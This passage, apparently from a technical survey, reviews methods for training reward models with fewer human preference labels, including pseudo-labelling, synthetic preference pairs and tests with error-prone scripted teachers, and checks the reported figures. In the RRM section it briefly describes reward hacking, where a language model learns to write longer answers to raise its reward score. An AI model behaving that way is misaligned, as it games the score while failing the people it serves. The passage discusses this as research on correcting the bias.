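
The condition is very demanding. Take 600 pairs, variance proxies of 1 and a failure probability $\alpha$ of 0.1. The smallest gap between the means that satisfies it has $t_l = t_w = t$, so

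$$1200\, e^{-t^2/2} \le 0.1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \sqrt{2 \ln 12000} \approx 4.33$$

and the means must be about 8.7 units apart. If the scores were normally distributed and independent, a model with such a gap would rank fewer than one pair in a billion wrongly. The inequality is somewhat stricter than necessary, but even an exact calculation for normal scores gives a gap of 7.5.

Real reward models are far from meeting this condition. The generative baseline in the GRAM experiments was right on 80% of pairs, which under the same assumptions corresponds to means only 1.2 units apart. The best threshold would then put about 28% of answers on the wrong side. More labelled pairs make the condition harder to meet, because one badly scored answer is enough to break the separation. With 6,113 pairs, the means must be 9.7 units apart.

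Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers only the labelled answers, so it doesn't guarantee that the pseudo-labels are correct. A threshold that separates the labelled answers this well would nearly always classify the unpaired responses correctly too if they followed the same two distributions, but SSPO takes them from a different dataset. The model has also trained on the labelled answers, so their scores are likely to be better separated than those of new answers.

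A deeper difficulty is that whether an answer wins depends on the alternative as well as its own quality, so even an excellent answer can lose. UltraChat responses weren't compared with alternatives, so it isn't clear what a correct pseudo-label for one would be. Fine-tuning data usually consists of answers that somebody considered worth imitating, and SSPO may train the model to avoid many of them.

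The method doesn't need the theorem, because some threshold always minimises the estimated risk, however much the two distributions overlap. The number of unpaired responses the threshold misclassifies matters more, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Scores from different prompts

A score threshold can fail even when a reward model ranks every pair correctly. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that training on pairs leaves the scores for different prompts incomparable. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss.

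In their example, a model scores the preferred and rejected answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, and each has a loss of 0.31. But the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the preferred answer to the second. A threshold of 50 would label both answers to the first prompt as winning and both answers to the second as losing. No threshold labels more than three of the four answers correctly.

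The usual test of a reward model can't detect this problem, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure cross-prompt accuracy, by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected answer from a randomly chosen pair. In the example, ordinary accuracy is 100% and cross-prompt accuracy is 75%.

SURF and SSRM don't have this difficulty, because they pseudo-label pairs. It arises only when a method labels a single answer by its score, as SSPO does. But SSPO's score is an average log-probability, and the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must sum to 1, so training can't add an arbitrary constant to every score for that prompt. Scores like (101, 100) are also impossible, because a log-probability is never above zero.

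Likelihoods still differ between prompts because some answers are more predictable than others. Consider a factual question and a request for a poem, with $\beta = 10$ as before.

| Prompt | Answer | Average log-probability per token | SSPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Preferred | −0.2 | −2 |
| Factual question | Rejected | −0.5 | −5 |
| Request for a poem | Preferred | −1.5 | −15 |
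| Request for a poem | Rejected | −1.8 | −18 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, each by 3 points. But a threshold of −10 labels both factual answers as winning and both poems as losing, and again no threshold labels all four correctly. SSPO standardises its scores before applying the threshold, but with the same mean and standard deviation for every prompt, so the order of the four scores doesn't change. Training on these pseudo-labels would make predictable text more probable and unusual text less probable, regardless of quality.

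Neither paper tests how often this happens with SSPO, although there is some evidence that the problem is not severe. Lee and colleagues plot the scores of winning and losing answers to a set of business questions at several stages of training, and the two distributions become clearly separate even though they combine all the prompts. But business questions probably resemble each other more than the prompts in a general collection do. One possible remedy is DPO's score, which measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the original model, so poems and factual answers would each start from their own baseline.

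### Centring and calibration (PerSPL)

PerSPL deals with this problem when labels are especially scarce. Its personalised reward model scores answers for a particular user, so it cannot simply pool everyone's comparisons. The unpaired responses are shared across users, but the same response may be a pseudo-winner for one user and a pseudo-loser for another.

PerSPL uses a frozen general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to turn each prompt and answer into a vector of 4,096 numbers. It then learns a few scoring directions that all users share (two or five, depending on the dataset) and a set of weights for each user to combine them. For a new user, it learns only the weights. As with VOTP's video model, much of the supervision comes from the existing model, which Skywork's developers had already trained on preference data.

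The first addition is a penalty on the mean $m$ of the two scores in each labelled pair:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \mathbb{E}\big[m^2\big], \qquad m = \frac{r^+ + r^-}{2}$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This pulls each pair towards zero without directly shrinking the gap. In the example, both (101, 100) and (1, 0) would become (0.5, −0.5), and a threshold of zero would separate all four answers. Xu and colleagues prove that the logistic loss for comparisons across prompts exceeds the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by at most a quarter of the variance of $m$, so bringing the pair means together limits the damage.

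Centring makes scores comparable by assuming that the typical answer to every prompt is equally good. If a user gets two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible ones to another, the penalty still pushes both pairs' scores towards the same mean.

PerSPL then calibrates the scores separately for each user. It gives every preferred answer a target of 1 and every rejected answer a target of 0, and fits a step function that may rise but never fall as the score increases. This is called isotonic regression. Suppose a user has made three comparisons, with these scores:

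| Score | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred | Preferred |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle answers are in the wrong order, so the function gives both the average of their targets. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an unpaired response that scores 0.8 becomes a pseudo-winner for this user and one that scores −1.5 becomes a pseudo-loser. PerSPL leaves out a response that scores 0, whereas SSPO would have to label it a pseudo-winner or a pseudo-loser.

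A fitted probability of 1 from three comparisons is overconfident, but the filter made little difference to accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points as the threshold varied from 0.5, which removes almost nothing, to 0.9.

PerSPL trains the reward model in rounds. The first round uses only labelled comparisons, and each later round adds the latest pseudo-labels through a loss like SSPO's, with the user's own threshold. PerSPL resets the model's weights to random values before each round, so earlier mistakes can carry over only through the pseudo-labels.

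### Results for known and new users

Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL on four datasets. The users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are simulated, while Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena contain real people's comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers. On each dataset, they measured accuracy for "seen" users, whose comparisons help train the shared part of the model, and for "unseen" users, who arrive later with a few comparisons each.

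Chatbot Arena is the most realistic test. It includes 38 active users, with 25 labelled comparisons for each seen user and 12 for each unseen user. The unlabelled pool came from another 3,166 comparisons with their labels removed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, not personalised | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.4 |
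| MRM | 80.7 ± 1.4 | 77.2 ± 1.6 |
| LoRe | 81.3 ± 2.1 | 78.4 ± 2.1 |
| PerSPL | 83.0 ± 3.0 | 81.0 ± 2.4 |

MRM and LoRe are personalised reward models that use only labelled comparisons. For seen users, PerSPL's lead over LoRe is smaller than the spread across PerSPL's runs. But both methods used the same division of users in each run, so the differences within runs are more informative. On average, PerSPL leads by 1.7 points for seen users (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5) and 2.7 points for unseen users (1.1 to 4.3).

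These intervals come from five runs that reassign the same 38 people to the two groups, so they don't measure how much the result would vary with other users. Xu and colleagues call the intervals descriptive. The test set contains 571 comparisons, so an overall lead of 2.2 points is about a dozen comparisons.

It is also unclear how much of PerSPL's lead over LoRe comes from unlabelled data. The two methods have the same type of reward head, but their training differs in other ways. On Reddit TLDR with 100 labels per seen user, LoRe scored 65.3 and PerSPL scored 70.7. Without centring or unlabelled data, PerSPL still scored 69.5, so most of its lead there came from other differences. There is no such ablation for Chatbot Arena.

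The ablations on the other datasets give the best evidence about centring. The figures are percentage accuracy for seen users. HelpSteer2 appears twice, once with simulated users whose tastes are more similar and once with users whose tastes are more varied.

| Training | HelpSteer2, similar users | HelpSteer2, varied users | Reddit TLDR, 100 labels | Reddit TLDR, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
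| Labelled comparisons only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| With centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| With unlabelled responses | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| With both | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Adding unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points without centring, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. Centring alone had almost no effect, as expected if its purpose is to make single answers comparable. This is strong evidence that pseudo-labelling unpaired responses can substantially reduce accuracy if their scores aren't comparable.

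Direct measurements of the pseudo-labels are less clear. Centring raised the precision of the most confident tenth of pseudo-labels by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2. On Reddit, where centring made the largest difference to accuracy, a similar measure fell by 1.2 ± 3.7 points.

The unlabelled responses helped even less for unseen users. With centring, they added between 0.0 and 0.6 points in the four settings, and the interval included zero in three of them. This is disappointing because new users have the fewest labels and would gain the most from a substitute for labels.

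It is hard to convert any of these results into a number of labels saved. On Reddit, accuracy for seen users without unlabelled data was 69.5 with 100 labels and 69.0 with 150. If 50 more labels per user don't raise accuracy, we can't say how many labels a gain of one or two points replaces. On HelpSteer2 with varied users, increasing the labels for each new user from 10 to 50 raised PerSPL's accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Something other than the number of comparisons seems to limit accuracy here, perhaps the fixed vectors from Skywork or inconsistency in each user's own choices.

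Unlabelled responses helped less when they came from different models than the labelled ones. Xu and colleagues used PersonalLLM, flipping 20% of the labels to make the task harder. The labelled answers came from six language models. When the unlabelled answers came from the same six, adding them raised overall accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%, averaged over ten runs. When they all came from two other models, the gain shrank from 3.2 points to 0.7. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points for seen users, but for unseen users it was 82.5%, slightly below the 82.7% achieved with labelled data alone.

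## Synthetic preference pairs for language reward models

SSRM, GRAM, SSPO and PerSPL add text that already exists. Developers can also make new pairs by altering the comparisons they have, as temporal cropping does with clips. No alteration of text is as clearly harmless as shifting an image by a few pixels, because changing one word can make a correct answer wrong, and a paraphrase can drop a detail that the user needed. A person or program therefore has to decide how to label each altered pair, which adds supervision that the original labels didn't contain.

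### Which label a rewrite should get

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils in Denver, and why. Here are an answer and two rewrites.

| Version | Text | Label when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 95 °C, because air pressure falls with altitude. | |
| Different style | **95 °C** (approximately). Reason: higher altitude, lower air pressure. | Tie |
| Correct fact removed | About 95 °C. | Original preferred |

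If the reward model scores the bold version 2 points higher, the tie label gives a loss of 1.13 instead of the minimum of 0.69, so training narrows the gap between the scores.

Both labels depend on the question. If the user hadn't asked why, the short answer might be better, and someone who wanted plain text might dislike the bold type. The short version can also introduce a length bias, because a reward model can correctly prefer the original either because it gives the reason or simply because it is longer.

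In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of the 700,000 comparisons they used. A reward model could therefore be right about 60% of the time by always choosing the longer answer. A language model trained on its scores would learn to write longer answers whether or not they were better. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what people wanted.

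### Pairing answers with other questions

RRM (robust reward model) does no rewriting. It combines each prompt's two answers with the two answers to each of two other prompts, chosen at random. These six answers make 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the original prompt, and RRM labels that answer as better. In the other six, neither answer belongs to the original prompt, and RRM labels the pair a tie.

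In the eight pairs with a winner, the on-topic and off-topic answers are each equally likely to have won or lost their original comparisons, so length doesn't predict the winner. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original comparisons and 50% of these eight pairs, it wins about 51% of all nine pairs. The data still includes the human labels, but a preference for long answers now reduces the loss much less.

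The rule assumes that even a rejected answer is better than an answer to a different question. This is usually true, but it can fail for safety data. If a prompt asks for dangerous instructions and the rejected answer provides them, an irrelevant answer would be better, but the program labels it as worse.

Most of the new pairs are also too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues sampled half of them at random and kept only those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off from the target by at least 0.2. Adding the original comparisons gave 2.4 million examples.

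They trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter language model. RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. They then used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO. With RRM, the resulting language model's answers shrank from an average of 2,416 characters to 1,723. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5% when adjusted for length, but only from 41.1% to 43.3% without the adjustment. The new answers thus won about as often as the old ones, although they were nearly 30% shorter.

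To test whether RRM removes biases other than length, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers and retrained both reward models. When choosing the best of 8 or 64 answers, RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

Training on off-topic answers doesn't help a reward model choose between two relevant answers when one contains a factual error. Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), therefore creates pairs of answers that differ in a single quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that matter, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of them while changing as little else as possible. An improved version should be preferred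 to the original, and the original to a degraded version.

Crome creates its standard neutral pairs without further rewriting. It attaches two existing answers, which may include rewritten ones, to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, the full and shortened Denver answers might reappear under a question about pruning roses, where both are useless. A reward model that scores longer answers higher gets the Denver comparison right but the rose comparison wrong. It has to take the question into account to get both right.

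Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs made by rewriting. One version paraphrases an answer, which may accidentally change its content. Another rewrites the rejected answer so that it has the preferred answer's content but keeps its original style. Every type of neutral pair improved results over training without neutral pairs. Pairs with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and pairs with matched content did best on a test of altered text.

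The experiments started with about 60,000 AI-labeled comparisons from UltraFeedback. Rewriting produced roughly 600,000 new pairs, and re-pairing added another 60,000. As in RRM, a baseline reward model trained on the original comparisons was then used to filter the new pairs, leaving only those it ranked incorrectly or with low confidence. The final training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original, so around 150,000 of the 660,000 synthetic pairs remained.

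This filter does the opposite of SURF's confidence threshold. It can keep the pairs that are hard for the reward model because Crome's labels come from the rewriting instructions instead of that model. But a pair with a wrong label also looks hard. Suppose failed rewrites make 5 of 100 synthetic labels wrong, and the baseline model predicts the opposite preference for all five. If the filter keeps 23 pairs, including those five, more than a fifth of them are mislabelled. Crome tries to remove failed rewrites in a verification step before the filter, so the actual share may be much lower.

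A theorem in the paper gives a reason to expect such rewrites to work. If each rewrite changes one relevant quality perfectly, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. But the theorem assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant feature. Removing the reason from the Denver answer also shortens it, which breaks the assumption. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that this happens in practice and use it to justify the neutral pairs.

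### Crome's gains and the model that writes the pairs

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT that read both answers together. The UltraFeedback column uses comparisons held back from training. reWordBench alters the RewardBench texts with changes meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases, typing errors or irrelevant additions. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct it because its developers hadn't released it.

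| Training data | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome, rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Crome, rewrites by Gemma-3-27B-IT | not reported | 85.2 | 67.9 |

Crome clearly improved robustness to altered text. On RewardBench, its average was higher than RRM's in all six combinations of language model and reward-model type. Most of the improvement came from safety and reasoning questions. In the table's setting, Crome's accuracy was 12.4 points higher than RRM's on safety and 7.1 points higher on reasoning. The paper's abstract gives slightly larger gains than its results table. On difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations.

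*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening that of relevant ones. This helps explain why Crome gains more, but Crome can also draw extra information from Gemini, which must be able to distinguish what is factual and safe to make an answer less so. The reward model can learn this distinction from the rewrites even if no original comparison contained it.

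Using the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT instead of Gemini for the rewriting cut Crome's lead over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. That may be true, but changing the model removed more than half of the lead. A useful baseline would have Gemini label the original pairs without rewriting them. If that improved the reward model as much, the rewriting would add nothing beyond Gemini's judgement.

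### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Crome generates many rewrites and discards most of them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that aims to find useful examples more directly. REFORM uses the reward model's scores to guide a search for answers the model misjudges, both good ones that score too low and bad ones that score too high. It then adds these to the training data with the correct preference and retrains the reward model.

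Each answer's label depends on which language model generated it. A model trained on the original preferences supplies the good answers, and one trained on reversed preferences supplies the bad ones. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether samples were labeled correctly, but Pathmanathan and Huang used the answers for training without human review. They suggest that people could label the answers in a further round. This might be a good use of a small label budget, because people would judge only answers that the current reward model seems to get wrong.

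REFORM makes new answers only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which Pathmanathan and Huang expect to have the most influence. They write that this adds 5% to the data, but in their table, Anthropic HH (human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness) grows by 10%, from 42,537 comparisons to 46,790. Their other dataset, PKU BeaverTails, also grows by 10%.

REFORM probably alters both the preferred and the rejected answer in each selected pair, since two new pairs for each of 2,127 comparisons would make 4,254, almost exactly the 4,253 in the table. But REFORM is supposed to discard any new answer that the reward model already scores correctly. If it does alter both answers, either every search found a mistake or the table lists the planned size of the dataset.

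The same table lists 340,296 examples for RRM, seven times as many as for REFORM. This is exactly eight times the original data, which matches RRM's output before filtering, when it contains each original comparison and half of the 14 new pairs made for it. Filtering reduced Liu and colleagues' own dataset to 3.4 times the original size. At that ratio, RRM would have about 146,000 examples on Anthropic HH, three times as many as REFORM.

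Another language model altered the test answers by making them wordier, repeating or misspelling parts of them, or capitalising words. REFORM was more robust than RRM to these changes on average, but slightly less robust to capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test comparisons per dataset, these drops amount to three and nine comparisons, so they could easily be due to chance.

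### Fewer biases or fewer labels

REFORM's smaller dataset reduces computing time but not the number of human labels needed. On Anthropic HH, REFORM and RRM start from the same 42,537 comparisons. The RRM and Crome papers likewise train every method on the full set of original labels. None of the three papers repeats its experiments with fewer labels, so none can show that augmentation replaces human labels.

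RRM and Crome can correct a bias that more human labels of the same kind wouldn't, which is different from replacing those labels. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, for example, collecting ten times as many comparisons won't change that percentage. Both methods rely on a decision that length or style shouldn't matter when the content is the same. Where users do prefer more detail or a particular format, the synthetic labels can contradict their choices.

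In Crome, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons was 74.6% without augmentation and 74.0% with it, while accuracy on altered text rose by almost 13 points. This suggests that synthetic pairs don't work like additional labels from the same source, which we would expect to improve accuracy on the held-out comparisons. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more real labels might not have raised the 74.6% either if the remaining errors came from inconsistent judgements. Training the baseline on a quarter and a half of the comparisons would have shown whether accuracy was still rising with more labels.

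Training an ordinary reward model on more and more human labels until it matched Crome would show how many fewer labels Crome needs, but part of that reduction would come from Gemini's knowledge. RRM would be a cleaner test because its labels come from a fixed rule, and REFORM's new labels come from language models trained on the original preferences.

### New pairs without new text

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) varies the number of preference labels. Its method, LENS, is meant for developers with few comparisons and creates synthetic preference pairs without generating text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The reward model is a small network that scores these vectors, so the synthetic examples can be vectors too.

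LENS uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and learns to rebuild the original from them. It represents an answer as a small cloud of possible positions in this 16-dimensional space, so that nearby positions also correspond to plausible embeddings. Another part of the loss pushes preferred and rejected answers apart. To make a new embedding, the program adds random noise $\eta$ to an answer's position $z$ and converts the result back with the decoder $g$:

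$$\hat e = g(z + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise has a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.01. The program generates several candidates and keeps those most probable under the learned distribution. It then pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, where at least one of the two is a new version, and assumes that the preference is unchanged. The paper's formula allows pairs from different prompts, although a rejected answer to one prompt may be better than a preferred answer to another.

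Tao and colleagues prove that the preference survives if the changes are small enough. Let $r^*$ be the best possible reward function. In the simplest case of their theorem,

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r\,(L_g t + \varepsilon)$$

where $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, $t$ limits the size of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in rebuilding an embedding. $L_r$ and $L_g$ limit how quickly the outputs of the reward function and the decoder can change. The paper gives no values for these two limits. If both were 1, its noise setting would make $t$ about 0.64 at 95% confidence. With the reported average error of 0.83 in place of $\varepsilon$, the amount subtracted would be 2.9. The average gap between real preferred and rejected answers was 2.86, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that even a typical pair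 kept its order.

Tao and colleagues checked synthetic labels directly by scoring the pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons. The model's ranking matched the synthetic label for 93.9% of pairs, so about one label in sixteen was wrong by this measure.

The proof of a further theorem seems to reverse an inequality. The theorem states that enough synthetic data reduces the reward model's error whenever there are at least 66 real comparisons. With $N$ real comparisons and unlimited synthetic ones, the ratio of the new error bound to the old one approaches $\rho N^{0.24}$, where $\rho$ is about 0.37 by the paper's estimates. Synthetic data lowers the bound only if this ratio is below 1, which requires *fewer* than 66 real comparisons. At 1,000, the number used in the main experiments, the ratio is about 1.9, so the corrected theory predicts no benefit.

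LENS improved reward models trained on 1,000 human comparisons from Anthropic HH. Tao and colleagues used the models to choose the best of 16 answers to each test prompt, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model from Skywork. The average score was 1.43 without augmentation and 2.20 when LENS expanded the training data to eight times its original size. Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without compressing them first, reached only 1.46, so the compression step matters. On Reddit summaries, LENS raised the score from 0.78 to 1.48.

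Synthetic text did less well than LENS. Llama wrote new answers, another reward model ranked them, and a fully trained reward model learned from the ranked answers. With eight times the original data, this method scored 1.93 on Anthropic HH. Generating the pairs took 3.6 hours, compared with 0.2 hours for LENS. The method also relied on far more human supervision than the original 1,000 labels, because the ranking model had learned from more than 100,000 comparisons. LENS generated its new pairs from the original 1,000 comparisons alone.

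Noise adds no information about what people prefer, so LENS probably helps by limiting overfitting. With 1,000 comparisons of 4,096-number vectors, even a linear reward function can usually fit every label, including the mistaken ones. Image shifts help a critic in a similar way. The experiments don't include a reward model that takes the 16 compressed numbers as input directly, or one with stronger conventional safeguards against overfitting, so it is unclear whether the synthetic pairs are necessary.

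The results also depend on the autoencoder's main regularisation weight. With four times the original data, the score peaked at 1.96 but fell to 1.23, below the result without augmentation, when the weight was five times its best value. As with SURF and VOTP, this setting would be hard to choose with few labels.

Tao and colleagues varied the number of real comparisons from 100 to 50,000 and found that fourfold augmentation helped throughout. With 100 comparisons, it raised the quality score, assigned by another reward model, from 0.68 to 0.93. An ordinary reward model with 1,000 comparisons scored 1.43, so the synthetic pairs fell far short of replacing the other 900 real ones. If the ordinary model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, it would reach 0.93 with about 215. On that rough estimate, LENS halved the human labels needed to reach that score.

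## Whether the savings hold with human teachers

Most of the savings reported for control tasks were measured with scripted teachers that always prefer the segment with more true reward. People misjudge segments, get tired and press the wrong key, and a method that trains on its own predictions may multiply their mistakes. Choosing a method's settings may also take labels that the experiments didn't count.

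### A scripted teacher with faults (B-Pref)

Testing every new method on people would be slow, so *B-Pref* provides a script that makes human-like errors. It starts by adding up the true reward of each segment. If both totals are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it declines to answer. If the totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it declares a tie. Otherwise it prefers segment 1 with probability

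$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}}$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $H$ the number of steps in a segment. Finally, it reverses its answer with probability $\epsilon$. The benchmark uses six teachers, five of which have a single fault.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
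|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, the rest 0 | Always prefers the larger total |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Chooses partly at random |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Gives more weight to later steps |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Declines when both segments are bad |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Declares a tie when the totals are close |

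The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. At 0 it picks at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it always picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$ it follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it picks the better segment 73% of the time when the total rewards differ by 1 and 99.3% when they differ by 5. The Stoc teacher therefore errs mostly on near ties, whereas the Mistake teacher errs at the same rate however large the difference, even when comparing a fall with a good walk. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, a difference of 1 would become 10, and the same teacher would hardly ever get that pair wrong.

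With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the total weight. Both thresholds are a tenth of the agent's current average reward per segment, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent earns 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment earns 30, so the Equal teacher declares a tie whenever the two segments' total rewards differ by less than 3.

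### Which faults do harm

*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and the reimplemented 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can give wrong answers at random. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties or skipped pairs worked even better than requiring a choice for every pair. This makes sense because a forced choice between two equally good segments trains the reward model on a difference that hardly exists.

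*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The first two columns are returns (maximum 1,000), and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Teacher | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100 | 48 |

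| 30% of answers reversed | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

With only 10% of answers reversed, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker-walk and 93 on Button Press. The last row is worse than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues gave PEBBLE twice as many comparisons at 30% errors as at 10% on three tasks, and four times as many on Hammer. The standard deviations on Hammer in the first four rows are between 34 and 45 points, so those rows can't be ranked on that task.

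Label smoothing, which GRAM uses, barely helped when teachers gave wrong answers. *B-Pref* found only marginal gains on Walker-walk with the Mistake teacher. When 30% of answers were reversed, Cheng and colleagues measured 425 with smoothing and 431 without it.

A rough calculation shows how errors affect the number of labels needed. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the answers is wrong at random, the most that one answer can carry falls from one bit to

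$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

which is 0.53 bits at 10% errors, 0.28 at 20% and 0.12 at 30%. By this measure, a teacher who errs 20% of the time has to answer 1.9 times as many questions as one who errs 10% of the time, and a teacher who errs 30% of the time has to answer 4.5 times as many.

RIME, which adds a filter against wrong labels to PEBBLE, also needed about twice as many comparisons to score about the same when the error rate rose from 10% to 20%. On Walker-walk, it scored 909 with 500 comparisons at 10% errors. At 20%, it scored 806 with 500 comparisons and 894 with 1,000. On Quadruped-walk, it scored 484 with 2,000 comparisons at 10% errors and 477 with 4,000 at 20%. At 30% errors, doubling the comparisons wasn't enough, and it scored only 741 on Walker-walk. The standard deviations are large, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, if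 a technique halves the number of labels needed, a teacher who errs 20% of the time instead of 10% may cancel the saving.

RIME drops a comparison when the reward model gives the teacher's answer a very low probability, and reverses the answer when that probability is below 1 in 1,000. SURF's stricter threshold, 0.999, requires the same confidence, but SURF uses it to add pseudo-labels to unlabeled comparisons. When 30% of the teacher's answers on Button Press were wrong, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%. RIME also trains the reward model to predict PEBBLE's novelty bonus before the first comparison, so that the filter doesn't start from random scores. A half-trained reward model can still cause RIME to drop or reverse a correct answer that depends on a single fatal step.

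### Re-runs of SURF

Cheng and colleagues also ran SURF with some wrong labels. They used five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each, and averaged the results.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50 | 43 | 86 |
| Sweep Into | 19 | 16 | 52 |
| Hammer | 26 | 11 | 42 |

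SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, although the differences on Button Press and Sweep Into are small compared with the spread. Cheng and colleagues add that some label-saving methods matched or beat PEBBLE at low error rates but failed as the rate rose. They conclude that these methods depend too heavily on good feedback.

SURF's confidence threshold suggests why it is vulnerable. If the teacher reverses 10% of answers at random, nobody can predict an answer with more than 90% certainty, so a well-calibrated reward model would never reach SURF's threshold of 0.99 and would produce no pseudo-labels at all. Any pseudo-label that does get through comes from a model that is overconfident, probably because it has memorised its labels, including the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues kept the thresholds that Park and colleagues had chosen for a perfect teacher. A lower threshold would admit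 more pairs, but it wouldn't make the model's confidence any more honest. (STRAPPER, which also uses pseudo-labels, held up better than PEBBLE when Kang and colleagues added errors, but they tested this only on Walker-walk.)

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because SURF has also lost to PEBBLE with perfect teachers. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on three locomotion and three robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 100 to 4,000 comparisons and five runs each. On a scale where SAC with the true reward scores 1, PEBBLE averaged 0.70 on locomotion and 0.36 on the arm tasks, while SURF averaged 0.55 and 0.31. Its Window Open test allowed only 100 comparisons, a quarter of what Park and colleagues had used.

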